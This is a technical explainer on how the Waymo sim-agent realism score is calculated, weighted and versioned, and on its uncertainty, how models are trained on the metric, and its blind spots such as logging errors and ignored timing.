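The evaluator also reports how often simulated road users collide, leave the road or run red lights. Wang and colleagues published these rates next to their realism scores. The rates are useful for diagnosis but don't count toward the score, which measures how probable the logged outcome was.

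### From simulated speeds to a likelihood

This example uses one car and one feature, speed. In the log, the car drove at about 9 m/s for four seconds and then at about 6 m/s for another four. If the evaluator sorts speeds into ten bins, each 2.5 m/s wide, then 40 of the car's 80 recorded steps fall in the 7.5–10 m/s bin and 40 in the 5–7.5 m/s bin, ignoring the moment it took to slow down.

The 32 rollouts have 80 steps each, which gives 2,560 simulated speeds for this car. The evaluator puts them all into one histogram, regardless of rollout or time step. Suppose 1,280 fall in the faster of the two bins, 128 in the slower one and the remaining 1,152 elsewhere.

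The evaluator then turns the counts into probabilities. It first adds a small constant, called a *pseudocount*, to every bin so that none is empty. Montali and colleagues used 0.1. With $n_b$ simulated values in bin $b$, $n$ values altogether and $B$ bins, the probability of bin $b$ is

$$p_b=\frac{n_b+0.1}{n+0.1B}.$$

The faster bin gets $1280.1/2561\approx0.500$ and the slower one $128.1/2561\approx0.050$.

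Now the log comes in. For each recorded step $t$, the evaluator finds the bin $b(t)$ that holds the logged speed and takes the logarithm of its probability. It averages these logarithms over the set $V$ of valid steps, meaning those at which the sensors were tracking the car, and exponentiates the result:

$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\ln p_{b(t)}\right).$$

Half the steps contribute $\ln 0.500=-0.69$ and half contribute $\ln 0.050=-3.00$. Their average is −1.84, so

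$$m=e^{-1.84}\approx0.16.$$

This number is the *component likelihood*, the probability of one feature's logged values under the simulated distribution. It is a geometric mean, so it falls sharply if the rollouts rarely include something the recorded driver did much of the time.

The order of the last two operations matters, because exponentiating before averaging would give $(0.500+0.050)/2\approx0.27$. PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator with its own version of the evaluator, originally exponentiated first, but its developers corrected the order to match Waymo's. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, an otherwise careful analysis that used PufferDrive, also describes the calculation in the wrong order.

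Smoothing matters when the recorded driver did something that no simulated driver did. The pseudocount gives an empty bin a probability of $0.1/2561$, or about 0.00004. If the car had spent 79 of its 80 steps in the bin with half the simulated values and one step in an empty bin, its component likelihood would be 0.44 instead of 0.50. Without the pseudocount, that one step would have had a probability of zero, making the component likelihood zero as well.

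The log can also have fewer valid steps than the simulation. If a lorry hid the car from the sensors after three seconds, the log would have only about 30 speeds to look up in the simulated histogram. The histogram would still cover all eight seconds because, as *SceneDiffuser* notes, entrants must supply every step, whether or not the log has a valid one to match. If the sensors recorded the car only while it was braking, those speeds would be compared with simulated speeds from the whole rollout.

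### Why a perfect copy scores less than 1

If the entrant had obtained the recorded future and submitted it 32 times, 1,280 of the 2,560 simulated speeds would fall in each of the car's two bins. Every recorded step would have a probability of 0.5, so the component likelihood would also be 0.5.

That is the best possible result for this car, apart from tiny effects of smoothing, because the average logarithm is highest when the simulated shares equal the recorded ones. With the same log, other sets of rollouts do worse:

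| Where the simulated speeds fall | Component likelihood |
|---|---|
| Half in each of the car's two bins | 0.50 |
| Half in one of them, a twentieth in the other | 0.16 |
| Evenly across all ten bins | 0.10 |
| All in one of the car's two bins | 0.006 |

The last row shows how heavily the calculation penalizes overconfidence. Its rollouts match the recorded speed exactly for four of the eight seconds, yet they score far worse than rollouts spread evenly over every possible speed.

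The maximum score therefore depends on how much the recorded road user's behaviour varied. A parked car stays in one speed bin, so a perfect copy of it scores almost 1. A simulation of a car that split its time equally among four bins can score at most 0.25. The score depends just as much on the width of the bins. If a single 5 m/s bin replaced the two in the example, the perfect copy would score 1, and the same rollouts would score 0.55 instead of 0.16.

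This also settles the contradiction about time. According to Waymo's 2025 rules, the evaluator approximates the distribution of the 32 simulations "at each step for each object". Read literally, this calls for a separate histogram of 32 values at each of the 80 steps. With ten bins, a perfect copy would then put all 32 values in the right bin at every step and score $32.1/33\approx0.97$.

Montali and colleagues tested such a copy with their *logged oracle*, a reference entry that submits the recorded future as every rollout. Its component likelihood was 0.561 for linear speed and 0.330 for linear acceleration. Both figures would be much higher if each time step had its own histogram, and Montali and colleagues say the oracle scores below 1 because the time steps are pooled. The formula in *SceneDiffuser*, whose authors all worked at Waymo, also pools the steps, and Cornelisse found that the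 code does too. The phrase "at each step" describes only the second half of the procedure, where the evaluator looks up each step's logged value in the single pooled histogram.

### Collisions and road departures

According to Cornelisse's reading of the code, each rollout gives a single yes or no per road user for collisions and for road departures. Each histogram therefore has two bins and 32 values, compared with 2,560 values for speed. A car that touches another for one step counts the same as a car that stays in contact for three seconds.

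Suppose the log contains no collision for a car, and the car collides in 4 of the 32 rollouts. The probability of the logged outcome is

$$\frac{28+0.1}{32+0.2}\approx0.87.$$

When the log has no collision, this component is therefore almost exactly the share of rollouts without one. If the log had a collision, only the four rollouts with a collision would match it, and the component would be $4.1/32.2\approx0.13$.

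The pseudocount for these features is probably smaller than 0.1. With 0.1, rollouts that always agreed with the log would score $32.1/32.2\approx0.997$, but the logged oracle scored 1.000 for both collisions and road departures. The pseudocount has little effect when the simulated outcomes are mixed. If 28 of 32 rollouts agree with the log, the likelihood is 0.875 without a pseudocount and about 0.873 with 0.1. The effect is large when the log shows a collision that no rollout reproduces, because the likelihood would be zero without the pseudocount.

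### Weighting and adding up

Each scored road user now has a likelihood for each feature. The next step, according to *SceneDiffuser*, is to take a plain average of each feature's likelihoods over the road users in the scene. If the example car, with a speed likelihood of 0.16, shared its scene with one parked car, with a speed likelihood of almost 1, the scene's speed component would be about 0.58.

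The formula in Montali and colleagues' paper covers only averaging over time, so this step is worth checking against the code. Averaging the logarithms over road users as well would give 0.40 for the same two cars.

What remains is to weight the components and average over scenes. With $m_{ij}$ for the component likelihood of feature $j$ in scene $i$, $N$ scenes and weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, the score is

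$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}w_j\,m_{ij}.$$

Because this is a plain weighted sum, averaging each feature over all the scenes first and weighting afterwards gives the same answer. Anyone can therefore recompute a published score from its published components. For SMART-R1 in 2025, the motion features contribute

$$0.05\times(0.3867+0.4078+0.5215+0.6614)=0.0989,$$

the interaction features (distance to the nearest object, collision and time to collision) contribute

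$$0.10\times0.3917+0.25\times0.9709+0.10\times0.8303=0.3649,$$

and the map features (distance to the road edge, off-road and red lights) contribute

$$0.05\times0.6820+0.25\times0.9554+0.05\times0.9817=0.3220.$$

The total is 0.7858, exactly the score that the paper reports.

This agreement points to an error in the original formula. As Montali and colleagues print it, the formula divides the sum by the number of features as well as the number of scenes, even though the weights already add up to 1. The evaluator evidently doesn't make the extra division. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* repeats the printed formula, which would give SMART-R1 a score of 0.079 and prevent any entry from scoring above about 0.1. *SceneDiffuser* also divides by the number of features but requires only that each weight lie between 0 and 1. That version is wrong too, because even with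 all nine weights at 1, the largest value it allows, the logged oracle would score 0.669, not the 0.722 that Montali and colleagues report.

The sources disagree about the weights because they describe different years, and each is right about its own. Montali and colleagues state that collisions and road departures count twice as much as the other features, "in the interest of promoting safety". Cornelisse puts them at 25% each, half of the whole score.

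With nine features, two of them doubled, there are eleven equal shares. Each ordinary feature should have a weight of 1/11, or 0.0909, and each doubled one 2/11, or 0.1818. Applying these to the logged oracle's components gives

$$\frac{0.561+0.330+0.563+0.489+0.485+0.881+0.713+2\times(1.000+1.000)}{11}=0.729,$$

slightly above the reported 0.722. If the weights are instead 0.09 and 0.18, the result is 0.722. The same rounded weights reproduce all 13 composite scores in Montali and colleagues' results to within 0.001, so these must be the weights that the evaluator used. They add up to 0.99, which means that every 2023 score is 1% lower than the formula implies. The error doesn't affect the rankings, since it shrinks every score in the same proportion.

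By 2025, collisions and road departures each had a weight of 0.25, five times that of a motion feature. The combined weight of the four motion features had dropped from 0.36 to 0.20. This would have given entrants good reason to prioritize different improvements in the two years. Compared with the same gain on collisions, an extra 0.01 on linear speed added half as much to the overall score in 2023 and only a fifth as much in 2025.

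PufferDrive's developers list the 2025 weight for time to collision as 0.05, but the SMART-R1 paper lists it as 0.10. The published scores support 0.10. With a weight of 0.05 and the other weights unchanged, SMART-R1's weighted component scores would add up to 0.744, or 0.783 if the weights were rescaled to add up to 1. Neither total matches the reported 0.7858.

The attraction of PufferDrive's evaluator is its speed. It runs on a graphics processor, and PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* puts the gain over Waymo's program at roughly 30 to 100 times, with 100 scenes taking less than a minute, including the simulation itself. But its scores aren't quite on Waymo's 2025 scale. On one set of scenes, a copy of the log scored 0.606 for motion, 0.846 for interaction and 0.961 for the map, and 0.832 overall. Those figures fit the 2025 weights with the red-light feature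 removed and the rest scaled up to fill the gap:

$$\frac{0.20\times0.606+0.45\times0.846+0.30\times0.961}{0.95}=0.832.$$

Collisions and road departures therefore make up about 53% of a PufferDrive score, compared with 50% of Waymo's.

### Four versions of the score

Waymo has kept the same basic method since 2023 while changing the features, the way it measures them and the weights.

| Version | Features | What changed in the measurements | Weights |
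|---|---|---|---|
| First 2023 version (V0) | Nine | Original method | Collision and off-road doubled |
| Corrected 2023 version (V1), December 2023 | Nine | More accurate detection of collisions and road departures | 0.18 for collision and off-road, 0.09 for the others |
| 2024 version, March 2024 | Nine | Smoother speeds and accelerations, rounded vehicle shapes, better off-road detection at overpasses, new histogram bins | Probably 0.25 each for collision and off-road, 0.20 for all motion features together |
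| 2025 version | Ten, with red-light violations added | Time to collision for vehicles only | 0.25 each for collision and off-road, the others as listed for 2025 |

The final results of the 2023 competition use the first version, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*. Montali and colleagues' paper reports the corrected version, which gave most entries higher collision, off-road and overall scores. A "2023 score" quoted without a version number could therefore come from either version, and two such scores may differ only because of the correction.

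The 2024 changes to the motion features address the noise that arises when speed and acceleration are computed from positions 0.1 s apart. Suppose a car drives at a steady 10 m/s, and the sensors place it 5 cm too far forward at one step. Its speed appears to jump to 10.5 m/s and then drop to 9.5 m/s, which implies braking at 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt. Many of the accelerations recorded in the earlier versions must have been this kind of noise. A smoother estimate spreads the error over several steps.

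In the same update, Waymo began representing road users as capsules, which have rounded ends, instead of rectangular boxes when checking for collisions. Real cars have rounded corners, so two that pass closely at an angle can have overlapping boxes without touching. Waymo also corrected its check for road departures near overpasses and adjusted the histogram bins. The new bins alone make the 2024 motion scores incomparable with earlier ones, because changing the bins changes the score, as it did when merging two bins raised the example from 0.16 to 0.55.

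Waymo's pages list no weights for 2024. Cornelisse's analysis of a nine-feature score gives 25% each to collisions and road departures and 20% to motion. PufferDrive's configuration for 2024 gives 10% to time to collision, and its weights add up to 100%. Together, these figures would leave 20% for the two distance features combined. So the heavier weights on collisions and road departures seem to have been introduced a year before the red-light feature.

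The reweighting had a large effect on scores. MVTE, the variant of the 2023 winning entry, scored 0.645 under the corrected 2023 version. With the same simulated motion and component scores, it would get 0.739 under the 2025 weights, assuming that its simulations always matched the log on red-light violations.

*RLFTSim* (2026) rescores older models this way, using the 2025 weights and setting the missing red-light component to 1 for all of them. This is much better than comparing scores from different years directly, but it slightly favours the older models. The paper on SMART-R1 compares eight models with measured red-light components, which range from 0.963 to 0.983. Assuming a value of 1 instead therefore raises the overall score by 0.001 to 0.002, more than the 0.0006 gap between the top two of those eight.

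Some papers still use the older versions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, from February 2026, describes nine features, with double weight on collisions and road departures. Four months later, Wang and colleagues used the ten features from the 2025 version. Before comparing scores from two papers, readers should check whether each score includes the red-light feature and whether the reported components and weights reproduce the reported total.

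## Reading a score: reference points, uncertainty and training on the metric

The best entry of 2023, MVTE, had a Waymo realism score of 0.645. Leading entries now score almost 0.79, but most of that rise comes from changes in the rules. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what very good and very bad agents get under the same rules and on the same scenes. The reader also needs to know how much chance could have changed the score, and whether the developers trained their agents to raise it.

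### What good and bad agents score

Montali and colleagues scored several deliberately simple entries alongside the competitors. These are results from the corrected 2023 version:

| Entry | How its agents move | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | To random positions close to the ego vehicle | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | Straight on at their last recorded speed | 0.287 |
| MTR+++ | Learned model, replanning every two seconds | 0.608 |
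| MVTE | Learned model, replanning ten times a second | 0.645 |
| Logged oracle | Exactly as recorded | 0.722 |

The random entry places all the road users on top of one another, so its collision component is 0.000. It still gets 0.734 for time to collision, while the logged oracle gets only 0.881. The random entry probably does this well because most road users aren't following anyone, so they get the same default value in the simulation and the log. The usable range of the score therefore runs from well above 0 to well below 1.

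Under the 2025 rules, the leading published entries are almost level. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, compare their own simulator, which predicts the surroundings from laser-scanner data before it moves the agents, with these rivals:

| Entry | Score under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 |
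| SMART | 0.7814 |

About 0.10 of the 0.14 rise in the best score since 2023 comes from the new scoring rules, and only 0.04 from better agents. This estimate relies on *RLFTSim*, which converts MVTE's score to the 2025 weights and gets 0.7469. The logged oracle's score also rose, from 0.722 to 0.829 on a fifth of the validation scenes, even though the oracle is a copy of the log and cannot have become more realistic.

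Published tables sometimes mix scores from different versions of the metric without warning. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports 0.7145 for its new model under the 2025 rules and lists an older model, TrafficBots V1.5, at 0.6988. *RLFTSim* lists TrafficBots V1.5 at 0.7167. Both papers give it the same subtotals for motion (0.4304) and interaction (0.7114), but the first gives a map subtotal of 0.8360 and the second 0.8871. Waymo added the red-light feature to the map group in 2025, so 0.6988 is almost certainly a 2024 score. When both are scored under the same rules, the two models are about level, and the new model's lead of 0.016 disappears.

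The same method can also have several published scores. RLFTSim's score is 0.7844 in the SMART-R1 paper (probably from an earlier submission), 0.7857 in the table above, and 0.7867 in its own paper, which sets the red-light component to 1. These differences are larger than the 0.0008 gap between first and fourth place.

### Placing a score between a floor and a ceiling

One way to make a score easier to interpret is to measure a very bad agent and the logged oracle on the same scenes, with the same program, and work out how far between them the score lies:

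$$S_{\text{norm}}=\frac{S-S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Cornelisse measured both ends on scenes whose logs contained no collisions or road departures. A random driving policy scored 0.454 and the logged oracle 0.820. If another model scored 0.750 on those scenes, its normalised score would be

$$\frac{0.750-0.454}{0.820-0.454}=\frac{0.296}{0.366}\approx0.81.$$

It is better to subtract the floor as well than to divide by the ceiling alone. Cornelisse suggests the simple division, which would give 0.91, but the random policy would then get 0.55, making it look about half as good as a human.

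The floor depends on what "random" means. Montali and colleagues' random entry puts everybody in the same place, which is partly why it scored so much lower than Cornelisse's policy. MVTE's normalised score in 2023 would be 0.86 with that entry as the floor and 0.82 with constant velocity. Constant velocity is the more informative floor, because any serious model should beat it.

Both reference points have to be measured on the same scenes as the model. AutoWorld scored 0.7865 on the test set but 0.7746 on Waymo's interactive validation scenes. Putting SMART-R1's test score of 0.7858 into the calculation above would give 0.91, but that figure would be meaningless because the scenes, the evaluation program and the number of features were all different.

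Even perfect agents can't be expected to reach a normalised score of 1, because a simulator has to allow for everything that could have happened, while the oracle has seen what did. For the oncoming driver who keeps going 70% of the time, a simulator with exactly the right probabilities averages 0.58, while the oracle would get 1. Some of the remaining gap between 0.7865 and about 0.83 must therefore be impossible to close, but nobody knows how much. *RLFTSim* acknowledges that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is inadequate, and not only because simulators are approaching perfection.

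### How sampling and replanning change the score

The same trained network can get very different scores depending on how its developers run it. Montali and colleagues tested this with Wayformer, a motion-prediction network. They had it replan ten times a second and submitted either 32 copies of its most likely future or 32 futures sampled according to their probabilities. The copies scored 0.338 and the sampled futures 0.421, although their average distance from the log was almost the same (6.82 m and 6.87 m).

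Montali and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based scores favour variety, which follows from how the evaluator builds its histograms. But variety doesn't explain the whole difference. The collision component rose from 0.449 to 0.635 and the off-road component from 0.305 to 0.413. Because both are double-weighted, they account for 0.053 of the 0.083 gain. Spreading the same number of collisions over different futures would hardly change the average collision component, which for most scenes is the share of collision-free rollouts. So the varied agents must also have crashed and left the road less often.

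Replanning frequency had an even larger effect. The version with identical rollouts scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second. At ten times a second it scored 0.338, and its average distance from the log grew from 2.50 m to 6.82 m. Its developers had trained the network only on recorded histories, so its errors build up each time it replans, and at the higher rate it replans 80 times in eight seconds instead of 16.

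The higher-scoring version is less suitable for testing a planner, because its agents don't respond to new events for half a second at a time. At 10 m/s, the car behind the ego vehicle could travel 5 m before starting to brake. Frequent replanning doesn't have to lower the score, though. MVTA, the model that MVTE builds on, replanned ten times a second and scored 0.636. Its developers had trained it in closed loop, so its training included recovering from its own errors.

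Developers can also raise a score by choosing among the futures that a trained network generates. AutoWorld steers its samples away from one another and away from collisions, road departures and impossible movements. Without this steering, its score on the interactive validation scenes fell from 0.7746 to 0.7597, a drop almost 20 times the gap between the top four entries. Lu and colleagues obtained their 0.7145 with best-of-128 selection. Such scores measure the network and its selection procedure together. If a developer leaves out the selection when testing a planner, the agents may be less realistic than the score indicates.

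### Putting an error bar on a difference

Some scenes are much easier to score well on than others, so a different set of scenes would have given a different average. If the scores of individual scenes have a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average over $N$ independent scenes is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt N}.$$

*RLFTSim* reports a standard error of 0.00033 for 44,097 validation scenes, which implies that $s$ is about 0.07.

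Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. Both models find the same scenes easy or hard, so a tester should subtract their scores scene by scene and study the differences. The *bootstrap* is a simple way to do this:

1. For each scene, subtract model B's score from model A's.
2. Draw as many scenes as there are in the set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
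3. Average the differences over the scenes drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The rest span a 95% interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the difference. Outsiders can only do this on the validation set.

Suppose the per-scene difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.03. On the 44,920 scenes of the test split, the standard error of the mean difference would be $0.03/\sqrt{44920}=0.00014$, and the 95% interval would extend 0.0003 either side of the measured difference. On a random subset of 5,000 scenes, it would extend 0.0008 either side. A gap of 0.0008, like that between AutoWorld and RLFTSim, would be clearly distinguishable from zero on the full test split but borderline on the subset. The gap of 0.0001 between AutoWorld and DecompGAIL would not be distinguishable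 from zero on either.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.03 is reasonable for closely related models. In *RLFTSim*'s scene-by-scene comparison of fine-tuned versions of one network, a difference of about 0.0003 was significant at the 0.1% level, which implies that the standard deviation of the per-scene differences was below about 0.03. These differences may vary more between models with different designs.

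These intervals are too narrow because the scenes aren't independent. Waymo cut its 576,012 scenes, each 9.1 seconds long, from 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds. That averages 5.6 scenes per recording, although only two fit without overlapping. If a model handles one awkward junction badly, that may count against it five or six times.

The remedy is to resample whole recordings. In step 2, the tester draws 20-second segments instead of scenes, and includes every scene cut from each segment drawn. To see how much this matters, suppose that every segment provides $m=5.6$ scenes and that the differences within a segment have a correlation of $\rho=0.5$. The standard error then grows by a factor of

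$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}=\sqrt{1+4.6\times0.5}\approx1.8.$$

| 95% interval for the difference | Full test set | 5,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Treating scenes as independent | ±0.0003 | ±0.0008 |
| Resampling by segment | ±0.0005 | ±0.0009 |

The subset needs a smaller correction because a random draw of 5,000 scenes rarely includes several from one segment. If a tester took the 5,000 scenes from consecutive parts of the recordings, the correction would be as large as for the full set.

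Resampling scenes also leaves out the variation between training runs. The SMART network scored 0.7755 as originally published and 0.7824 when *RLFTSim* retrained it, with both scores converted to the 2025 weights. The difference, 0.0069, is more than eight times the gap between the top four entries. Scene resampling can only compare two finished networks, so showing that one method is better than another requires several training runs of each.

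### Training agents to raise the score

Waymo allows only three submissions to the test set every 30 days, which makes it hard to tune a model to the test scenes by trial and error. But the calculation and the recorded futures of the training scenes are public, so developers can train directly on the score.

SMART-R1 is the clearest example. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes four stages of training, starting from the small version of SMART, which has 7 million adjustable parameters:

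1. **Imitation.** The network learns to predict the next recorded movement of each road user, in 64 passes through the training data.
2. **Practice at recovering.** The network drives the agents itself. At each step it picks, from the movements it considers most likely, the one that stays closest to the log, and learns to prefer it. This is the CAT-K method, and it takes 16 passes.
3. **Reinforcement learning on the score.** The network generates complete rollouts and the official evaluator scores them. The training program subtracts 0.77, roughly the network's usual score. If the result is positive, it makes the chosen movements more likely, and if negative, less likely. A penalty keeps the network close to its earlier behaviour.
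4. **More practice at recovering.** The network repeats the second stage for another 16 passes, to restore any human-like behaviour that it lost in the third.

On the test set, the original network scored 0.7814, a version with only the imitation-based fine-tuning scored 0.7846, and SMART-R1 scored 0.7858. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 0.0012 of the total gain of 0.0044. The scene-level error bars above suggest that 0.0012 is more than chance variation between scenes, but the paper doesn't show how much this gain would vary between training runs.

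Over 60% of this last gain came from the off-road likelihood, which has a weight of 0.25 and rose from 0.9524 to 0.9554. The scores for collisions (0.9702 to 0.9709), red lights (0.9805 to 0.9817) and angular acceleration (0.6588 to 0.6614) also improved. Linear speed hardly changed (0.3868 to 0.3867), and distance to the nearest object got slightly worse (0.3922 to 0.3917). One would expect this from training on a score that puts half its weight on two components, and it gives little sign that the simulated drivers became better at choosing their speeds or gaps.

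The paper also tried leaving out stages and concluded that the full sequence works best, but it used only 2% of the validation scenes, about 880. The full sequence scored 0.7746, compared with 0.7740 without the fourth stage and 0.7734 without the third and fourth. With the spread assumed earlier, the 95% interval for such a difference would be about ±0.002, so these results can't establish how the three versions rank.

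There is little evidence from measures outside the score. The usual measure is the distance from the log to the closest rollout. On the test set, this distance was 1.307 m with imitation-based fine-tuning alone and 1.289 m for SMART-R1, but on the 2% validation sample it rose from 1.398 m to 1.419 m. Even a clear improvement would be only partly independent evidence, because this measure uses the same logs as the score and doesn't test the ego vehicle with an outside planner.

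*RLFTSim* also trains on the score, but gives each rollout its own reward. The evaluator scores a set of rollouts, then repeats the calculation with one left out. If leaving it out lowers the score more than leaving out a typical rollout would, the training program makes that behaviour more likely. Its developers compared this with rewarding the agents just for avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

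| Training reward | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | Closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 1.30 m |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 1.31 m |
| Avoiding collisions and road departures | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 1.36 m |

Training on the score reduced collisions almost as much as training against them directly. That is reassuring, though collisions already make up a quarter of the score. The last row is more informative, because its agents crashed less and stayed on the road more than the original network but scored no better.

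AutoWorld reached the top of the table without any reward-based training, so high scores don't require it. But its sampling procedure penalises collisions and road departures, the two most heavily weighted components, which also steers its simulations towards higher scores.

An independent comparison would use measures that neither the training nor the sampling procedure targets. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) partly does this. It compares the fine-tuned SMART network, trained on 52 days of human driving, with agents trained through *self-play*, which means driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored 0.755, self-play agents with added regularisation 0.725, and those without it 0.68. But SMART collided more often than the self-play agents and completed fewer of its driving tasks.

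## Checking what the score misses

SMART scored higher than the self-play agents although it collided more often, so a higher Waymo realism score doesn't always mean better traffic. A tester can investigate why by changing one thing in a set of rollouts and recomputing the score. Cornelisse ran several such experiments with PufferDrive's version of the evaluator and published the code. Other researchers have described scenes where sensible behaviour scored badly. Most of these critics develop agents that score below the leading imitation models, which gives them a motive to look for faults, but the calculation is public and anyone can repeat their tests.

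### Collisions count once per rollout

Cornelisse started with the logged oracle, which scored 0.82 on her scenes without logged collisions or road departures. She then marked road users as having collided, without changing their paths. The score fell to 0.57 when she added one collision to every rollout, but it barely moved when she put all the collisions into a single rollout, even with a collision at every time step.

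Both results follow from the evaluator's single yes or no for each road user in each rollout. The collision component has a weight of 0.25, so with collisions in $k$ of the 32 rollouts the score is about

$$0.82-0.25\times\frac{k}{32}.$$

This gives 0.57 when $k=32$ and 0.81 when $k=1$, however many steps of that one rollout contain a collision.

Counting at most one crash per rollout is a reasonable way to measure how often crashes happen. Cornelisse objects that a car that collides once is very different from a car that collides ten times. But time steps are a poor way to count crashes, because if a simulator lets two cars keep moving after they touch, their outlines may overlap for 20 steps during a single crash. Counting rollouts does leave out severity, so a tap in a traffic jam counts as much as a head-on crash. Recording the change in speed at impact as well would fix this. *Human-like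 autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* did so for the crashes its agents caused. The worst crash changed the agent's speed by 14.80 m/s when the agents had trained without human data, and by 7.36 m/s when they had trained with a little.

The experiment also shows how much of the score depends on rare events. Collisions and road departures make up half of the score, and Cornelisse argues that they outweigh ordinary driving. A tester can check this for any published comparison by removing the two components and rescaling the rest. Doing so shrinks SMART-R1's small lead over its imitation-only version from 0.0012 to about 0.0006. Because rescaling doubles the contribution of the remaining features, they account for only about 0.0003 of the original lead, and about three quarters of it came from collisions and road departures.

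### Errors in the recordings

Waymo's logs contain false collisions, because small measurement errors can make two outlines overlap. If none of the 32 rollouts reproduces a road user's false collision, that road user's collision component is close to zero.

Cornelisse checked 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the logged trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. She attributes these to labelling errors because the dataset records ordinary driving. This is convincing for collisions, since real crashes must be very rare in nine-second clips of normal traffic. It is less certain for road departures, because drivers do sometimes clip a kerb or turn into a driveway outside the mapped road. If the count includes pedestrians, correctly labelled people walking on the pavement would also count as road departures.

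She then compared two imaginary drivers on 5,000 scenes. One reproduced the log exactly. The other followed the same paths, but she set all its collision and off-road records to "no". This error-free driver scored 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th out of 36 on the public leaderboard.

The direction of this result is certain, but its size is puzzling. Each mismatch costs nearly the whole component, so the two error rates should lower the score by about

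$$0.25\times(0.042+0.163)\approx0.05.$$

Cornelisse doesn't give the exact copy's score on these scenes. If it was close to the 0.82 she measured on clean scenes, the drop was about 0.10, twice what her error rates imply. This may be because she counted errors only among the road users that Waymo lists for prediction, and she says the others have more errors. The leaderboard position is also only a rough guide, because Waymo scored the official entries on different scenes with its own evaluator.

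Wang and colleagues counted only moving road users and found far fewer errors. In their sample of recordings, 0.56% of moving road users had a collision and 1.59% left the road. They excluded stationary vehicles because detection noise often makes them overlap something from the start. They also used different scenes and a different method of detecting contact, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from excluding stationary vehicles. A tester should measure the error rate on the scenes and road users that the score will use.

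High-scoring models probably reproduce many of the logged road departures. If 16.3% of the scored trajectories in the test set left the road, agents that always stayed on it would score about 0.84 on the off-road component. SMART-R1 scored 0.9554, which would mean that its agents leave the road in many of the same cases as in the log, perhaps because those road users were already off the road when the simulation began.

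*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) shows how the errors affect scores in individual scenes. In one scene, sensor noise made recorded vehicles overlap, so simulated vehicles that kept safely apart got a low likelihood score for collisions. In another, the recorded vehicle touched the road edge, so agents that stayed on the road scored almost zero on the off-road component.

It would be easy to blame every such drop on bad labels. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) tested several ways of training a traffic model further, and some of them made the agents safer but lowered their score:

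| Further training | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | Closest rollout to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 12.4% | 15.3% | 1.32 m |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 8.7% | 11.3% | 2.12 m |
| A2C | 0.703 | 7.5% | 10.7% | 2.01 m |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 9.3% | 12.0% | 1.46 m |

All three methods use reinforcement learning to penalise crashes, but only GRPO also keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In a plot of one car's endpoints across 256 rollouts, those from REINFORCE and A2C were clustered in a small area. The closest rollout also moved further from the log, which is consistent with a loss of variety. These agents lost points at least partly because their behaviour had become less varied than people's, which the score should penalise.

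In another test from the same paper, the model generated extra rollouts and discarded unsafe ones. Road departures fell from 15.3% to 5.2%, and the score rose from 0.724 to 0.758. Most of the removed departures were evidently not in the log.

A tester can check whether label errors affect a comparison by setting aside every trajectory whose log contains a collision or road departure, inspecting a sample to see which of these events are real, and rescoring both models on the remaining trajectories. If the ranking changes, the errors were influencing it. The capsule shapes Waymo adopted in 2024 should prevent some false contacts at corners, but the changes it lists for 2025 don't remove false collisions.

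### The order of events and the links between features

The evaluator pools each feature over all eight seconds, so rearranging the time steps of a rollout leaves the histogram unchanged. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing 20 m ahead of a car. In the log, the driver slows down before the crossing. In the simulation, the driver goes past at full speed and slows down afterwards, on an empty road:

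| Time | Recorded driver | Simulated driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | Brakes from 10 to 5 m/s | Holds 10 m/s |
| 2–4 s | Holds 5 m/s | Brakes from 10 to 5 m/s |
| 4–6 s | Speeds up from 5 to 10 m/s | Holds 5 m/s |
| 6–8 s | Holds 10 m/s | Speeds up from 5 to 10 m/s |

Both cars travel 60 m, and both spend two seconds braking, two seconds at 5 m/s, two seconds speeding up and two seconds at 10 m/s. Their speed and acceleration histograms are identical, so 32 copies of the simulated drive would get the same likelihoods for these features as 32 copies of the recorded one. But the recorded driver is travelling at 5 m/s when he reaches the crossing, three seconds into the drive, while the simulated driver reaches it a second earlier at 10 m/s.

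Average displacement error would detect this, because the two cars are 5 m apart on average, but it would also penalise a driver who behaved properly and set off a little later.

Montali and colleagues deliberately ignored timing to give agents more flexibility. That is a good reason to accept a driver who brakes half a second later than the one in the log, but not to treat braking after a crossing as equivalent to braking before it.

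A compromise is to divide the eight seconds into four two-second windows and give each its own histogram. In the first window, every simulated speed is 10 m/s while the recorded speeds fall from 10 to 5 m/s, so the likelihood drops sharply. A simulated driver who braked half a second late would still share most of the recorded speeds in each window. The drawback is that each histogram would have only 640 values instead of 2,560.

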